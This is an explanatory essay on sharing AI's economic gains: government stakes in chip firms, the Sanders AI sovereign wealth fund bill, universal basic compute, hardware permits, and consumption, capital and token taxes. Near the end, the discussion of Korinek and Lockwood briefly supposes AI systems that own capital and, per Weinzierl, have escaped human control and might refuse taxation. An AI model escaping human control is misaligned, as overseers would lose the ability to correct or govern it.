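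By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent, during a broad rally in chip stocks. A gain of that size would turn the government's $8.9 billion investment into about $44 billion, a profit of roughly $100 per American. But the government has no fund through which to pass this money on. Trump ordered plans for one in February 2025, yet Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute as saying that "no formal fund exists". The government may also lose its stake, since a shareholder lawsuit seeks to unwind it, Fortune (2026) reported.

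In late 2026 Trump suggested that the government might also take a stake in Nvidia. As of 1 December he had not raised the idea with the company, and nobody had announced a size, price or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). If the government took the same percentage of Nvidia as it took of Intel, it would have a claim on about $26 billion of profit a year at Nvidia's latest rate, or $76 per American, though Nvidia would decide how much of that to pay out.

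### The Sanders bill

Sanders proposed a far larger transfer in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. Each covered company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. It would lose no cash, but each existing shareholder's percentage stake would halve.

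The bill applies to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Covering all of these businesses is an advantage because pledges from AI developers alone would miss the income of hardware owners.

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the two sides could not share directors, lend to each other or form joint ventures. Nvidia would be a fairly easy case, since nearly all its revenue comes from data centres. A company that runs its search engine, advertising and AI models on the same machines would be much harder to divide. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders concedes that a public stake in a mixed business is complicated.

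Sanders justifies the levy by arguing that AI companies built their models from books, journalism, code and conversations that belong to everyone, mostly without permission or payment. DeHaven replies that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's argument is strongest for companies that train models on this material and applies less to companies that make chips or robots. And if the material came from all of humanity, it is unclear why only Americans should receive the payments.

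The fund would start with about $7 trillion, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Each year, Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. The table assumes that the full 5 per cent goes to direct payments, with no running costs deducted.

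| | At the bill's estimate | If share prices halve |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all companies covered | $14 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Value of the public half | $7 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| Yearly payout at 5% | $350 billion | $175 billion |
| Payment per person | $1,023 | $512 |

The average cushions a sudden fall only briefly. If prices halved in the middle of a year, the payment would be about $768 for that year and $512 for the next. The public would own half of every company, so it would bear half of any loss. Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if values fell, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have invested no money to lose.

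The fund could struggle to find the cash for its payouts. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, and it does not require companies to pay dividends. For the fund to collect $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total, because private shareholders would receive the same amount. That total is about 2.7 times Nvidia's yearly profit at its latest rate, and many AI companies are still spending heavily to grow. If the fund's managers instead sold 5 per cent of its shares every year, the public holding would shrink from 50 to about 30 per cent within ten years.

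The transfer would still be strongly progressive. According to Gardels, the richest 10 per cent of Americans own 93 per cent of shares. If AI shares are distributed the same way, and ignoring foreign shareholders, the other 90 per cent would give up shares worth about $490 billion and receive about $315 billion every year in return. Charity would also bear some of the cost, since the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI would fall from 26 per cent to 13 per cent.

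Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. But the idea has support beyond the left. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that Trump has discussed voluntary stakes in AI companies and said of himself and Sanders that on economics "we have certain things that aren't that far apart".

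### When a free share leaves investment unchanged

The most common economic objection is that investors will build less if the government takes half of what they own. That depends on how the government treats new investment, as a comparison with a cash-flow tax shows.

Under a cash-flow tax, the government refunds a percentage of the cost of each investment and later takes the same percentage of the proceeds. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent and a project costs 100. The government refunds 50, so investors put in the other 50. The table shows what happens a year later.

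| Proceeds of the project | Investors' return without the tax | Investors keep, after the tax | Investors' return with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4% | 52 | 4% |
| 108 | 8% | 54 | 8% |
| 130 | 30% | 65 | 30% |

Investors who need 8 per cent reject the project that yields 104 and accept the other two, exactly as they would without the tax. The government has in effect bought half of each project at cost. From the project that yields 130, it gets back its 50, a normal return of 4, and 11 of the 22 in rent.

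A public shareholding has the same effect when a company invests its own earnings. Suppose a fund owns half of a company that has 100 in cash. If the company paid the cash out, the fund would receive 50. If the company invests it, the fund gives up that 50 in exchange for half of the proceeds. The forgone dividend takes the place of the refund, so a project that was worth doing before the fund held shares is still worth doing.

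The part the fund gets for free is its half of everything the company already owned when it handed over the shares. The handover is therefore a one-time levy on existing capital. A data centre that has already been built will keep running whoever owns it, so the levy need not reduce output.

Korinek and Lockwood add that a one-time levy on existing capital is efficient only if nobody expected it and nobody expects another. Suppose investors see a 20 per cent chance that the government will take half the proceeds of a new project. Their expected proceeds fall by a tenth, so they will fund a project that costs 100 only if it would return 120 before any levy, instead of 108. A government that has just raised $7 trillion from a levy would find it hard to prove that it will never impose another.

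The Sanders bill fails this test by design. Start-ups would owe half their shares once their AI revenue passed $200 million, and their backers would know this from the beginning. Backers who put in $100 and expected their stake to be worth $150 would count on keeping only $75. Many would not invest, and some companies would try to stay below the threshold.

Established companies would face a similar problem whenever they raised money. If a company issued new shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury for free. Suppose it needs 100 from new investors for a project that will be worth 130. The investors want shares worth 100, and the Treasury receives shares worth another 100. The company gives up shares worth 200 for a project worth 130, so its existing owners lose 70. The existing owners would approve the project only if it were worth at least 200.

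Companies could avoid this by borrowing or using their profits, but young companies often have no profits and struggle to borrow. Paying staff in shares, which is common in AI, would also become more expensive than paying them in cash.

Changing the bill could remove the problem with new shares. The fund could buy its half of each new issue at the same price as everyone else, or let its percentage fall as the company grew. Buying would need public money, and letting the percentage fall would leave the public with a smaller portion of a larger company.

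Even a well-designed fund would not be perfectly neutral. When a company spends money, the fund bears half the cost through the dividends it forgoes, but nobody refunds half of a founder's unpaid work. A founder with 10 per cent of a company would be left with 5 per cent and have less reason to work for its success. This may matter little to someone who already expects billions, but it could matter more to someone deciding whether to start a company.

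### Putting everything in one industry

A fund that holds only AI shares is riskier than one that owns thousands of companies in many industries, as Norway's does. Families that relied on $1,023 each would struggle if the payment fell to $512.

AI shares are risky, but they also partly insure people who live on wages. If AI companies succeed by replacing workers, the fund pays out more just as wages fall. If AI disappoints, the fund pays out less, but people keep their jobs. A typical AI investor gets less of this benefit because they already own plenty of AI shares.

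The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers but competition kept AI companies' profits low. Customers and other industries would then receive the gains, and the fund would pay little when people needed it most. The fund proposed in OpenAI's paper would handle this better than the one in the Sanders bill, because it would also invest in companies that use AI. A fund could start with donated or taxed AI shares and gradually exchange some of them for a broader mix of investments.

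### A regulator that owns what it regulates

A government that holds shares in AI companies also buys their products, investigates them and decides what safety rules they must follow. DeHaven argues that such a government cannot remain neutral in these roles. The report of OpenAI's offer appeared days after the government delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. With a stake in OpenAI, the government would have a financial interest in such decisions.

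The Sanders fund would also give every citizen a financial stake in AI companies. A safety rule that lowered AI share prices by 10 per cent would cut the fund's value by $700 billion and each person's yearly payment by about $102. Politicians would find it harder to defend the rule, even if it was worth the cost. Zuckerman suspects that protection from regulation is part of the fund's appeal to AI companies.

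A public stake in one company could lead officials to favour it over its rivals. Intel's board papers included advice to weigh the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* describes departments promising to use state power to raise the value of their investments. Defenders can reply that governments already have an interest in company profits because they tax them, but that interest is spread over the whole economy. Equal stakes in all AI companies would remove the reason to favour one of them, though officials would still have a reason to favour the industry.

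Public ownership could also make bailouts more likely. The Decoder reports this concern about a government stake in OpenAI. The Sanders bill would prohibit using the fund's money to bail out a failing company. But Congress could still use other money, and might feel pressure to do so if millions of people depended on the fund's payments.

### Who would use the votes

A main purpose of Sanders's fund is to give the public enough control to block harmful decisions and slow AI down. The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, including any with extra votes. Because private shareholders rarely all vote the same way, a single owner with half the votes would usually win.

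A commission of seven would cast these votes and choose directors for each company's board. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests. This could protect the public from dangerous products, but could also shrink the dividends the fund is supposed to pay. The American Action Forum, a conservative research group, expects government directors to distort companies' incentives and slow innovation.

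The bill has some substantial safeguards. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. They could not coordinate the behaviour of competing companies. But the president would choose all seven commissioners, four from names put forward by the Senate majority leader and three from names put forward by the Speaker of the House. The minority party's committee leaders would only have to be consulted, and only on five of the seven. A party that held the presidency and both chambers would have a great deal of influence over the commission.

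The government has already used a stake to direct a company. The Nation (2026) reports that the administration forced US Steel to reopen a plant in Illinois within months of gaining partial control over the company, and presents this as an example of what public ownership can achieve. Others will judge such decisions by who makes them. Progressives are already considering how to use the government's stakes for their own goals, Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*.

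If the aim is only to share money, the simplest option is for the fund to hold non-voting shares. The public would receive the same dividends, and politicians would have no new way to run the companies. People who also want democratic control over AI would see this as giving up half of the plan. They could seek that control through legislation instead, which would also apply to companies in which the public owned no shares.

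### What shares add to ordinary tax

The public already receives part of AI companies' profits through the 21 per cent US federal corporate tax. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded "JUST. TAX. THEM." in a post quoted by Axios. In some ways the existing tax resembles a cash-flow tax, because companies can deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately. A profitable company that spends $100 on servers pays $21 less tax that year, and the government later takes 21 per cent of what the servers earn.

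The Sanders fund would come on top of this. From another $100 of profit, the government would take $21 in tax and the fund would own half of the remaining $79, bringing the public's total claim to $60.50. A cash-flow tax of 60.5 per cent would give the public the same share of future projects without having to break up companies or appoint directors.

Shares have some advantages over a tax. A company can move profits abroad to reduce its tax, but the fund would own half of those profits wherever the company reported them. The fund would also gain if the company became more valuable before making any taxable profit. A later Congress could cut the tax rate for every future year with one vote, but shares already in the fund would stay there until someone sold them or gave them back.

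## Sharing computing power instead of money

Universal basic compute would give everyone a share of the computing power that AI runs on, rather than a claim on a company's earnings, as a shareholding does. Altman suggested it on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024 as a possible alternative to universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount of cash regularly and without conditions. He imagined each person getting a "slice of GPT-7's compute", referring to a future OpenAI model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

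In a July 2025 interview with the comedian Theo Von, Altman talked about dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among everyone on Earth, who could use, sell or pool their shares (eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*). *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that by May 2026 he no longer believed fixed cash payments alone would be enough, and favoured universal basic compute or public wealth funds.

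### Three meanings of the phrase

Altman's descriptions fit at least three arrangements. The first is a right to use a model, like a free account with a monthly allowance. The company that runs the model decides how fast it responds, which requests it refuses and when a newer version replaces it. The second is a tradable claim on hardware time, which gives the holder a number of hours on a particular type of chip to run any software or to sell. The third is ownership of a chip or part of a data centre. The owner collects what the hardware earns after costs and must pay to replace it when it wears out.

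A slice of GPT-7 sounds like a right to use a model, but permission to resell it makes it more like a claim on hardware time. Altman's remark that "You own like part of the productivity", quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, suggests ownership. If OpenAI retired GPT-7, an allowance for that model would become worthless, but a claim on chip time could be used to run its successor. Someone who owned a chip would still have it, though it would be ageing.

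An allowance can also sound far more generous than it is. Altman told Von that each person might receive "one trillion tokens", according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the million. At $1 per million, a trillion tokens would cost $1 million, and eight billion such allowances would cost about 63 times the world's yearly output. The allowances would be affordable only if tokens became thousands of times cheaper, which would make each allowance worth far less. Allowances worth 1 per cent of world output in total would come to about $158 each.

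### One person's share

Suppose the government gives someone 100 hours a month on an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Buyers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the 100 hours would sell for $274 a month, or $3,288 a year.

If better chips cut the price of computation by 75 per cent, the value of the share would depend on how the law defined it.

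| Definition of the share | H100-hours a month, or the equivalent | Price per hour | Value a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, under any definition | 100 | $2.74 | $274 |
| Later, fixed amount | 100 | $0.685 | $68.50 |
| Later, fixed percentage, if total capacity has doubled | 200 | $0.685 | $137 |
| Later, fixed percentage, if total capacity has grown eightfold | 800 | $0.685 | $548 |

The fixed amount can still run the same AI tutor as before, but a person who sells it to buy groceries loses three quarters of the income. A fixed percentage, s, is worth s × p × Q, where p is the price of a unit of computation and Q is the total supply. It gains value only if supply grows faster than the price falls, so that total spending on computing power rises.

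### Cash or compute

Suppose the 100 hours come from a company's data centre, and the recipient sells them back to that company for $274. The chips do the same work they would have done anyway, and $274 moves from the company to the recipient, just as if the government had taxed the company and paid out the money.

Training a large model takes thousands of connected chips at the same time, so brokers would have to bundle many people's hours to sell them. If the brokers charged 10 per cent, the recipient would keep about $247.

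A tradable share is therefore a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of compute. That price is volatile. In one week of November 2026, the implied rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 4.7 per cent to $9.52 an hour, while that of the B300 fell by 5.7 per cent to $10.85 (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)). A household that relied on its share to pay the rent would need savings for months when the price was low.

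If the government banned resale, the share would help only people with a use for it. A programmer who already rents 150 hours a month could rent 100 fewer and save $274, so the share would be worth as much to her as cash. A pensioner who would pay $20 for the few hours he can use would get $20 of benefit from a share that could have sold for $274. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because people could use their hours to run a company's computing jobs and charge for the results.

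In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare proposals of this kind to the older choice between giving poor people cash and giving them food stamps. They offer three reasons a government might give people control of capital directly instead of money to buy it. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership might give a few people undue political influence, which harms everyone else. The state might do some things more cheaply in bulk, such as investing in private firms that are closed to small savers.

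Monthly chip time does little to help people who save poorly, because they can't store unused hours and can spend the money from any they sell. It doesn't give small savers a way to invest in private firms either. The argument about political influence is more promising, but it only works if people can withhold their share, as striking workers withhold labour. Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme version in which each citizen owns equipment with a "kill switch" that can redirect, stop or even destroy it. They acknowledge that this may sound cartoonish and that such mechanisms could put critical infrastructure at immense risk.

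A claim on hours gives people much weaker control, because the company that runs the chips has to honour it or a court has to enforce it. If most people sell their hours every month, the large buyers decide what the machines do. Trammell and Ho also think the underlying fear may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly.

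### Permits to build computing hardware

A government could leave computing power with companies and charge them for permission to build it. Growiec and colleagues discuss one such proposal from *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. Countries in the agreement would cap their production of computing hardware and robots and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. Each state would auction tradable building permits and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Unlike universal basic compute, this would give people money rather than computing power.

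The price of a permit depends on the cap. Suppose a machine will bring in 150 and cost 100, including a normal return for investors. Companies would bid up to 50 for permission to build it, and the state would collect that rent. Without a cap, they would keep building until another machine brought in only 100, and a permit would be worth nothing. Permits raise money by keeping hardware scarce, which makes computing power more expensive.

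The cap in *AI 2040* is mainly a safety measure. Rodriguez and Cox report, in their summary of a podcast interview about the plan, that the cap would limit growth to one doubling a year. A government that came to rely on the revenue might be tempted to set the cap at whatever level raised the most money.

Growiec and colleagues consider the permits equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income. They expect evasion to be harder than with an ordinary capital tax, because companies pay before they build and governments monitor the zones. But the permits cover only new machines, and a cap on new supply raises what existing machines earn. Companies that built early would keep that gain unless the state also charged them, for example through a compute tax.

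The dividend would reach $1 million per person by 2035, according to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. Paying that to roughly 270 million American adults would take more than twice the world's 2026 output. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but presents its effects as predictions, and the $1 million prediction depends on extraordinary growth.

### Would a share of hardware keep up?

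The case for sharing compute has three premises: hardware will stay scarce after software becomes plentiful, hardware owners will earn most of the gains, and a share of the hardware will grow with the economy without an annual vote.

The premise about scarcity rests on the full automation scenario of Growiec and colleagues. Even in that scenario, if robots rather than computers became the tightest limit, robot owners would earn most of the gains, and people given a share of computing power would miss out on them. Hardware can take a growing part of national income even as each unit of computation gets cheaper, so falling prices do not refute the premise. But with prices falling, people would benefit from that growth only if their share were a percentage of total computing power.

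Owners may earn the gains, but their hardware becomes obsolete. If rental prices fell by 30 per cent a year, the rate at which hardware lost value in Albrecht's example, the yearly revenue from renting out 100 hours a month would drop from $3,288 to about $553 after five years. The owner would also have to pay for electricity and maintenance, and save for a new chip. A company does this for its shareholders by reinvesting some of its earnings. Shares in companies that own hardware are therefore a better long-term holding than the hardware itself.

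Growiec and colleagues give a good reason for payments to grow automatically. A fixed cash payment would soon be too small to matter in a fast-growing economy, and owners of capital would lobby for it to rise more slowly than their own income. Giving people a fixed percentage of computing capacity would avoid this yearly argument, but so would a law that pays out a fixed percentage of compute revenue in cash, and a legislature could repeal either one.

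Resale creates a further risk if people can sell their right to all future hours. A family in debt might give up a lifetime's share for a few thousand dollars, and large companies could buy up millions of shares. Growiec and colleagues warn that universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in capital and a right to its income, would lose its effect on inequality if people could transfer or accumulate their holdings. Shares of compute carry the same risk. A workable rule would let people sell each month's hours but bar them from selling or borrowing against the hours of future years. Trammell and Ho note that Americans already cannot borrow against their Social Security benefits.

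### Public research clouds

Some companies already contribute computing power to a common pool, though it serves researchers rather than the whole population. The US National Science Foundation and other federal agencies launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Publicly funded supercomputers supplied some of the capacity and companies donated more. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. If all $50 million were spent renting H100s at the October 2026 price, it would pay for about 18 million hours, enough to run 2,080 chips for a year. In 2023, a federal task force had recommended a far larger programme, costing $2.6 billion over six years.

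Researchers and teachers at US institutions apply to the pilot by describing their project and the resources it needs, and reviewers grant successful applicants a limited allocation. The first round, in May 2024, supported 35 projects. Giving computing power instead of money works better here than it would for the general public, because every recipient has a use for it and has asked for a specific amount. Donors may also find it cheaper than giving cash, since spare capacity costs them little, and researchers who learn to use a company's products may later become customers.

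The British government put £225 million of taxpayers' money into Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which opened in 2025. If its computing time were divided equally, each person in Britain would get about 40 minutes a year on one chip. That is too little to be much use to anyone, but reviewers can give a single medical project thousands of hours.

### What a compulsory contribution would have to measure

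A law requiring companies to contribute computing power would need a unit to measure it. Chip-hours are a poor unit because an hour on a B200 rents for about three and a half times as much as an hour on an H100. Tokens have the same problem, since a token from a weak model is worth less than one from a strong model. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* gives a blended daily price across many models. That price could set the value of an average token allowance, but it would overvalue allowances from the weakest models.

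If the contribution were set in dollars, someone would still have to choose the price for converting it into computing hours. The median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 an hour in the same October week, compared with $2.74 in EconoTimes' transaction index. A company that owed $100 million would have to deliver about 28 million hours at the advertised rate, or 36 million at the transaction price.

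The law would also have to specify when the hours are available and for how long. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) distinguishes short-term access from commitments of one or two years. Without such rules, companies could hand over scattered overnight hours and keep the connected chips that large projects need. Inspectors would have to count the chips that companies use themselves as well as those they rent out, or a company could avoid contributing by renting out nothing.

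A contribution measured in hours also takes a share of revenue, whether or not the company makes a profit. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and takes in 40 a year, of which 30 covers electricity, staff and wear. That leaves 10, and investors need 8. If the company must give away a fifth of its hours, it loses 8 in revenue and still pays all its costs, so only 2 remains and nobody builds the data centre. If it gave up a fifth of its profit instead, it would lose 2 and investors would get the 8 they need. The government could reduce the hours owed to allow for costs, but it would have to measure those costs, as it already does when it taxes profits.

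## Taxes on AI and what each one falls on

Governments could tax AI's tokens, chips, robots, electricity or profits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups the options by what they tax and lists who would pay, such as data centre operators, chip importers or employers. A tax's effect on the economy depends more on what it ultimately falls on, which is usually consumption, rent or the normal return to capital.

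The data centre earns 30, and its investors need 8 of that to invest. A tax on the normal return falls on the 8, and a tax on rent falls on the other 22. The centre's owners pay a consumption tax when they spend, like everyone else, whatever the centre earns.

A consumption tax does little harm to investment because it leaves the reward for saving unchanged. Suppose someone with $100 can earn 8 per cent by investing it for a year. Under a 25 per cent consumption tax, they can buy $80 of goods now or $86.40 of goods next year, which is still 8 per cent more. Under a 25 per cent tax on investment returns, they can buy $100 of goods now or $106 next year, so the reward for saving falls to 6 per cent.

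### Standard advice for today's economy

Korinek and Lockwood begin with what tax theory recommends while most people still work. Governments should raise most of their revenue from wage taxes and broad consumption taxes, and tax most goods at the same rate. They should redistribute more when wages are more unequal, up to the point where the loss of work outweighs the gain in fairness. They should also tax pollution and other harms, along with land and anything else in fixed supply, although these taxes raise limited sums. The same theory recommends taxing rent and sparing the normal return.

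Much of this advice rests on a theorem that Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1976. A progressive tax on earnings can redistribute as much as a special tax on yachts, and more efficiently, because it doesn't also push people away from yachts towards other luxuries. The theorem assumes that how much people work does not affect which goods they prefer. The theorem also counts against taxing the normal return, since a tax on saving is a special tax on goods that people buy later. Some prominent tax economists disagree and would tax capital income without exempting the normal return.

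### Stage 1: wages fade and people still do the consuming

In the first of Korinek and Lockwood's two stages, AI takes over more and more work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Wage taxes bring in less, and consumption taxes replace them as the main source of revenue.

Consumption taxes can do this because they apply to spending regardless of where the money came from. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages and on the wealth people already own when the tax begins. A 25 per cent consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on both. As wages disappear, the tax on existing wealth remains, and it takes a share of large fortunes without discouraging anyone from building new data centres. Like the one-time levy on shares, though, it takes part of what people saved under the old tax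 rules.

Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend more of what they earn, but what the government does with the money matters more. Suppose one person spends $20,000 a year before tax and another spends $200,000. A 25 per cent tax takes $5,000 from the first and $50,000 from the second. If the government divides the $55,000 equally between them, the first person ends up $22,500 better off and the second $22,500 worse off.

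The rates would have to be high. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its present taxes. Supporting people who no longer earn wages would require a much higher rate. Under the formula above, the rate would be 100 per cent if public payments funded half of all consumption, and 400 per cent if they funded four fifths.

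At such rates people would try hard to avoid the tax. They might buy on the black market, or do for themselves what they would otherwise pay for, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood would respond by setting higher rates on goods that people use alongside untaxed ones. They would accept a modest tax on the normal return, as a second-best way to redistribute, if consumption taxes still could not raise enough.

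Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, thinks this shift would be a smaller change from the present than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), a response to an early draft, he points out that most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and that the US income tax exempts so much saving that for most households it resembles a consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood largely accept this in their final version. Weinzierl also expects abundance to keep consumption tax rates fairly low, which is harder to accept. Abundance makes the existing functions of government cheaper relative to output, but a consumption tax that supports half of all consumption needs a rate of 100 per cent, however rich the country is.

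Weinzierl considers the loss of work a bigger problem than the loss of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood's model allows redistribution only through equal payments to everyone, but he would prefer to subsidise work that people find meaningful and the market does not reward. Korinek and Lockwood reply that paying people to work makes sense only if the work benefits others or if workers underestimate how much it benefits them.

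### Why it matters where in the supply chain a tax falls

A tax on something that businesses use to make other things wastes resources that a tax on the finished product would not. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved this principle, which economists call production efficiency, in 1971.

Suppose a company translates manuals and sells them to households. It can buy AI processing for 50, or use an older method with more human checking for 54. Its other costs are 50 either way. The government can charge either 10 per cent on all AI processing or 5 on each finished manual.

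| | No tax | 10% tax on AI processing | Tax of 5 on the finished manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method the company chooses | AI, at 50 | Older method, at 54 | AI, at 50 |
| Resources used | 100 | 104 | 100 |
| Price to the household | 100 | 104 | 105 |
| Revenue | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The tax on processing raises the cost of AI to 55, so the company switches to the older method. The household pays 4 more and the government receives nothing. With the tax on the finished manual, the household pays 5 more and the government receives all 5.

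Even when the company keeps using AI, a tax on every sale taxes the processing twice. A 10 per cent tax on the processing raises its cost from 50 to 55, and the manual's price before its own tax from 100 to 105. Another 10 per cent on the manual brings the final price to 115.50. A company that ran its own model would pay the tax only once and could charge 110, so the tax would favour large companies that do everything themselves. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases.

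### Stage 2: AI systems keep what they earn

Consumption taxes fail if income never reaches human consumers. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own the capital and spend most of what they earn on more data centres, power plants and robots. The same problem would arise if a few people owned the AI industry and already had everything they wanted. The only way to share the gains would then be to tax the capital itself, including its normal return.

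They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI systems own capital of 100, which grows to 120 by the end of the year, after the systems' own spending. If the government takes 4 per cent of that, people receive 4.8 and the AI systems keep 115.2 to invest. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow.

To find the best rate, Korinek and Lockwood assume that a person's satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, so that a 1 per cent increase is worth the same to rich and poor. They write β for the weight people give to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's. With β at 0.96, next year counts for 96 per cent as much as this year, the year after for about 92 per cent, and so on. The rate, τ, then follows in four steps:

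1. Each year people consume the fraction τ of the grown capital. The fraction 1 − τ remains to grow again, so capital in year t contains the factor (1 − τ) multiplied by itself t times.
2. The logarithm of consumption in year t is therefore ln τ + t × ln(1 − τ), plus terms that the tax rate does not affect.
3. Add up all future years, using the weights 1, β, β² and so on. The term ln τ gets a total weight of 1/(1 − β), which is 25. The term ln(1 − τ) gets β/(1 − β)², which is 600.
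4. At the best rate, the gain from taking slightly more now equals the loss from slower growth: 25/τ = 600/(1 − τ). The solution is τ = 0.04, or in general τ = 1 − β.

This 4 per cent tax applies to the whole stock of capital rather than to income. In the example, it takes 4.8 of the 20 in growth, as much as a 24 per cent income tax would.

The growth rate does not appear in the answer. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer, so they need the extra less. With logarithmic satisfaction the two effects cancel exactly. Korinek and Lockwood's more general formula allows either effect to be stronger:

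τ = 1 − β^σ × R^(σ − 1)

Here R is the factor by which capital grows before tax, so a net return of 20 per cent gives R = 1.2. The new term, σ, measures how readily people shift consumption between years when the reward for waiting changes. If the reward rises by 1 per cent, people raise next year's consumption relative to this year's by σ per cent. The logarithmic case is σ = 1, and Korinek and Lockwood regard values below 1 as more realistic.

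With β at 0.96 and σ at 0.5, β^σ is 0.980 and R^(σ − 1) is 0.913. Their product is 0.894, so the best tax rate is about 11 per cent. People who dislike uneven consumption want more income early, before growth has made them rich. From capital of 100, they would receive 12.7 in the first year instead of 4.8, but their income would then grow by 7 per cent a year instead of 15. The lower tax would provide more annual income after about 14 years.

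The 4 per cent figure is best understood as an illustration of the trade-off. It depends on the strong assumptions that the return stays at 20 per cent however much capital accumulates, and that the AI systems spend the same share on their own purposes whatever the tax rate. If they responded to the tax by spending more before the government could collect, the best rate would change. The rate also depends heavily on β, and a β of 0.99 would give a rate of 1 per cent in the simple case.

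The largest assumption is that the government can collect the tax. Weinzierl asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let people tax them, and suspects that taxation would mean little in such a world. If people remain in charge, he sees less difficulty than Korinek and Lockwood do. Governments already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, and he thinks they are right to, because these taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate. He expects that benefit to outweigh the lost investment, particularly in a world of plenty. Korinek and Lockwood's model cannot show whether he is right, because it gives legitimacy no value.

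### Token taxes

A token tax is a tax on the use of an AI model. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the fullest case for one in *Position*, proposing that AI providers owe a surcharge equal to a percentage of what they bill. Each country would collect the surcharge on sales to customers there, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive revenue.

Irwin and colleagues present it as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over people. Suppose an employer pays 8 per cent payroll tax. A worker who earns 100 then costs 108, so the employer will replace her with software that costs 105, even though the software costs more before tax. An 8 per cent tax on the software would raise its cost to about 113, and she would keep her job.

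The proposal does not do this because it exempts business use. Irwin and colleagues adopt the exemption from Korinek and Lockwood to avoid the waste in the translation example. Under their tax, a student who pays for a chatbot would owe tax, but a company that replaced a thousand clerks with AI agents would not. The exemption suits a tax meant to raise money with little waste, but it defeats the purpose of a tax meant to make employers reconsider replacing workers. Cutting payroll tax and raising consumption tax would also remove the bias against workers, without taxing AI that replaces nobody.

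Irwin and colleagues devote much of their paper to enforcement. AI providers could under-report their tokens, bill for an expensive model while running a cheap one, or hide the tokens that a model uses in its reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that run the models check the figures in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the provider's reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
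2. If that fails, the provider pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway uses a similar method to tax oil.
3. If that fails too, auditors inspect the model and count the tokens directly.

They acknowledge that the first two stages require solving open technical problems, so for now every audit would need the third stage, which companies are likely to resist because it exposes trade secrets. Companies that run open models on their own hardware wouldn't use cloud companies at all. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding these companies through an international register of advanced chips.

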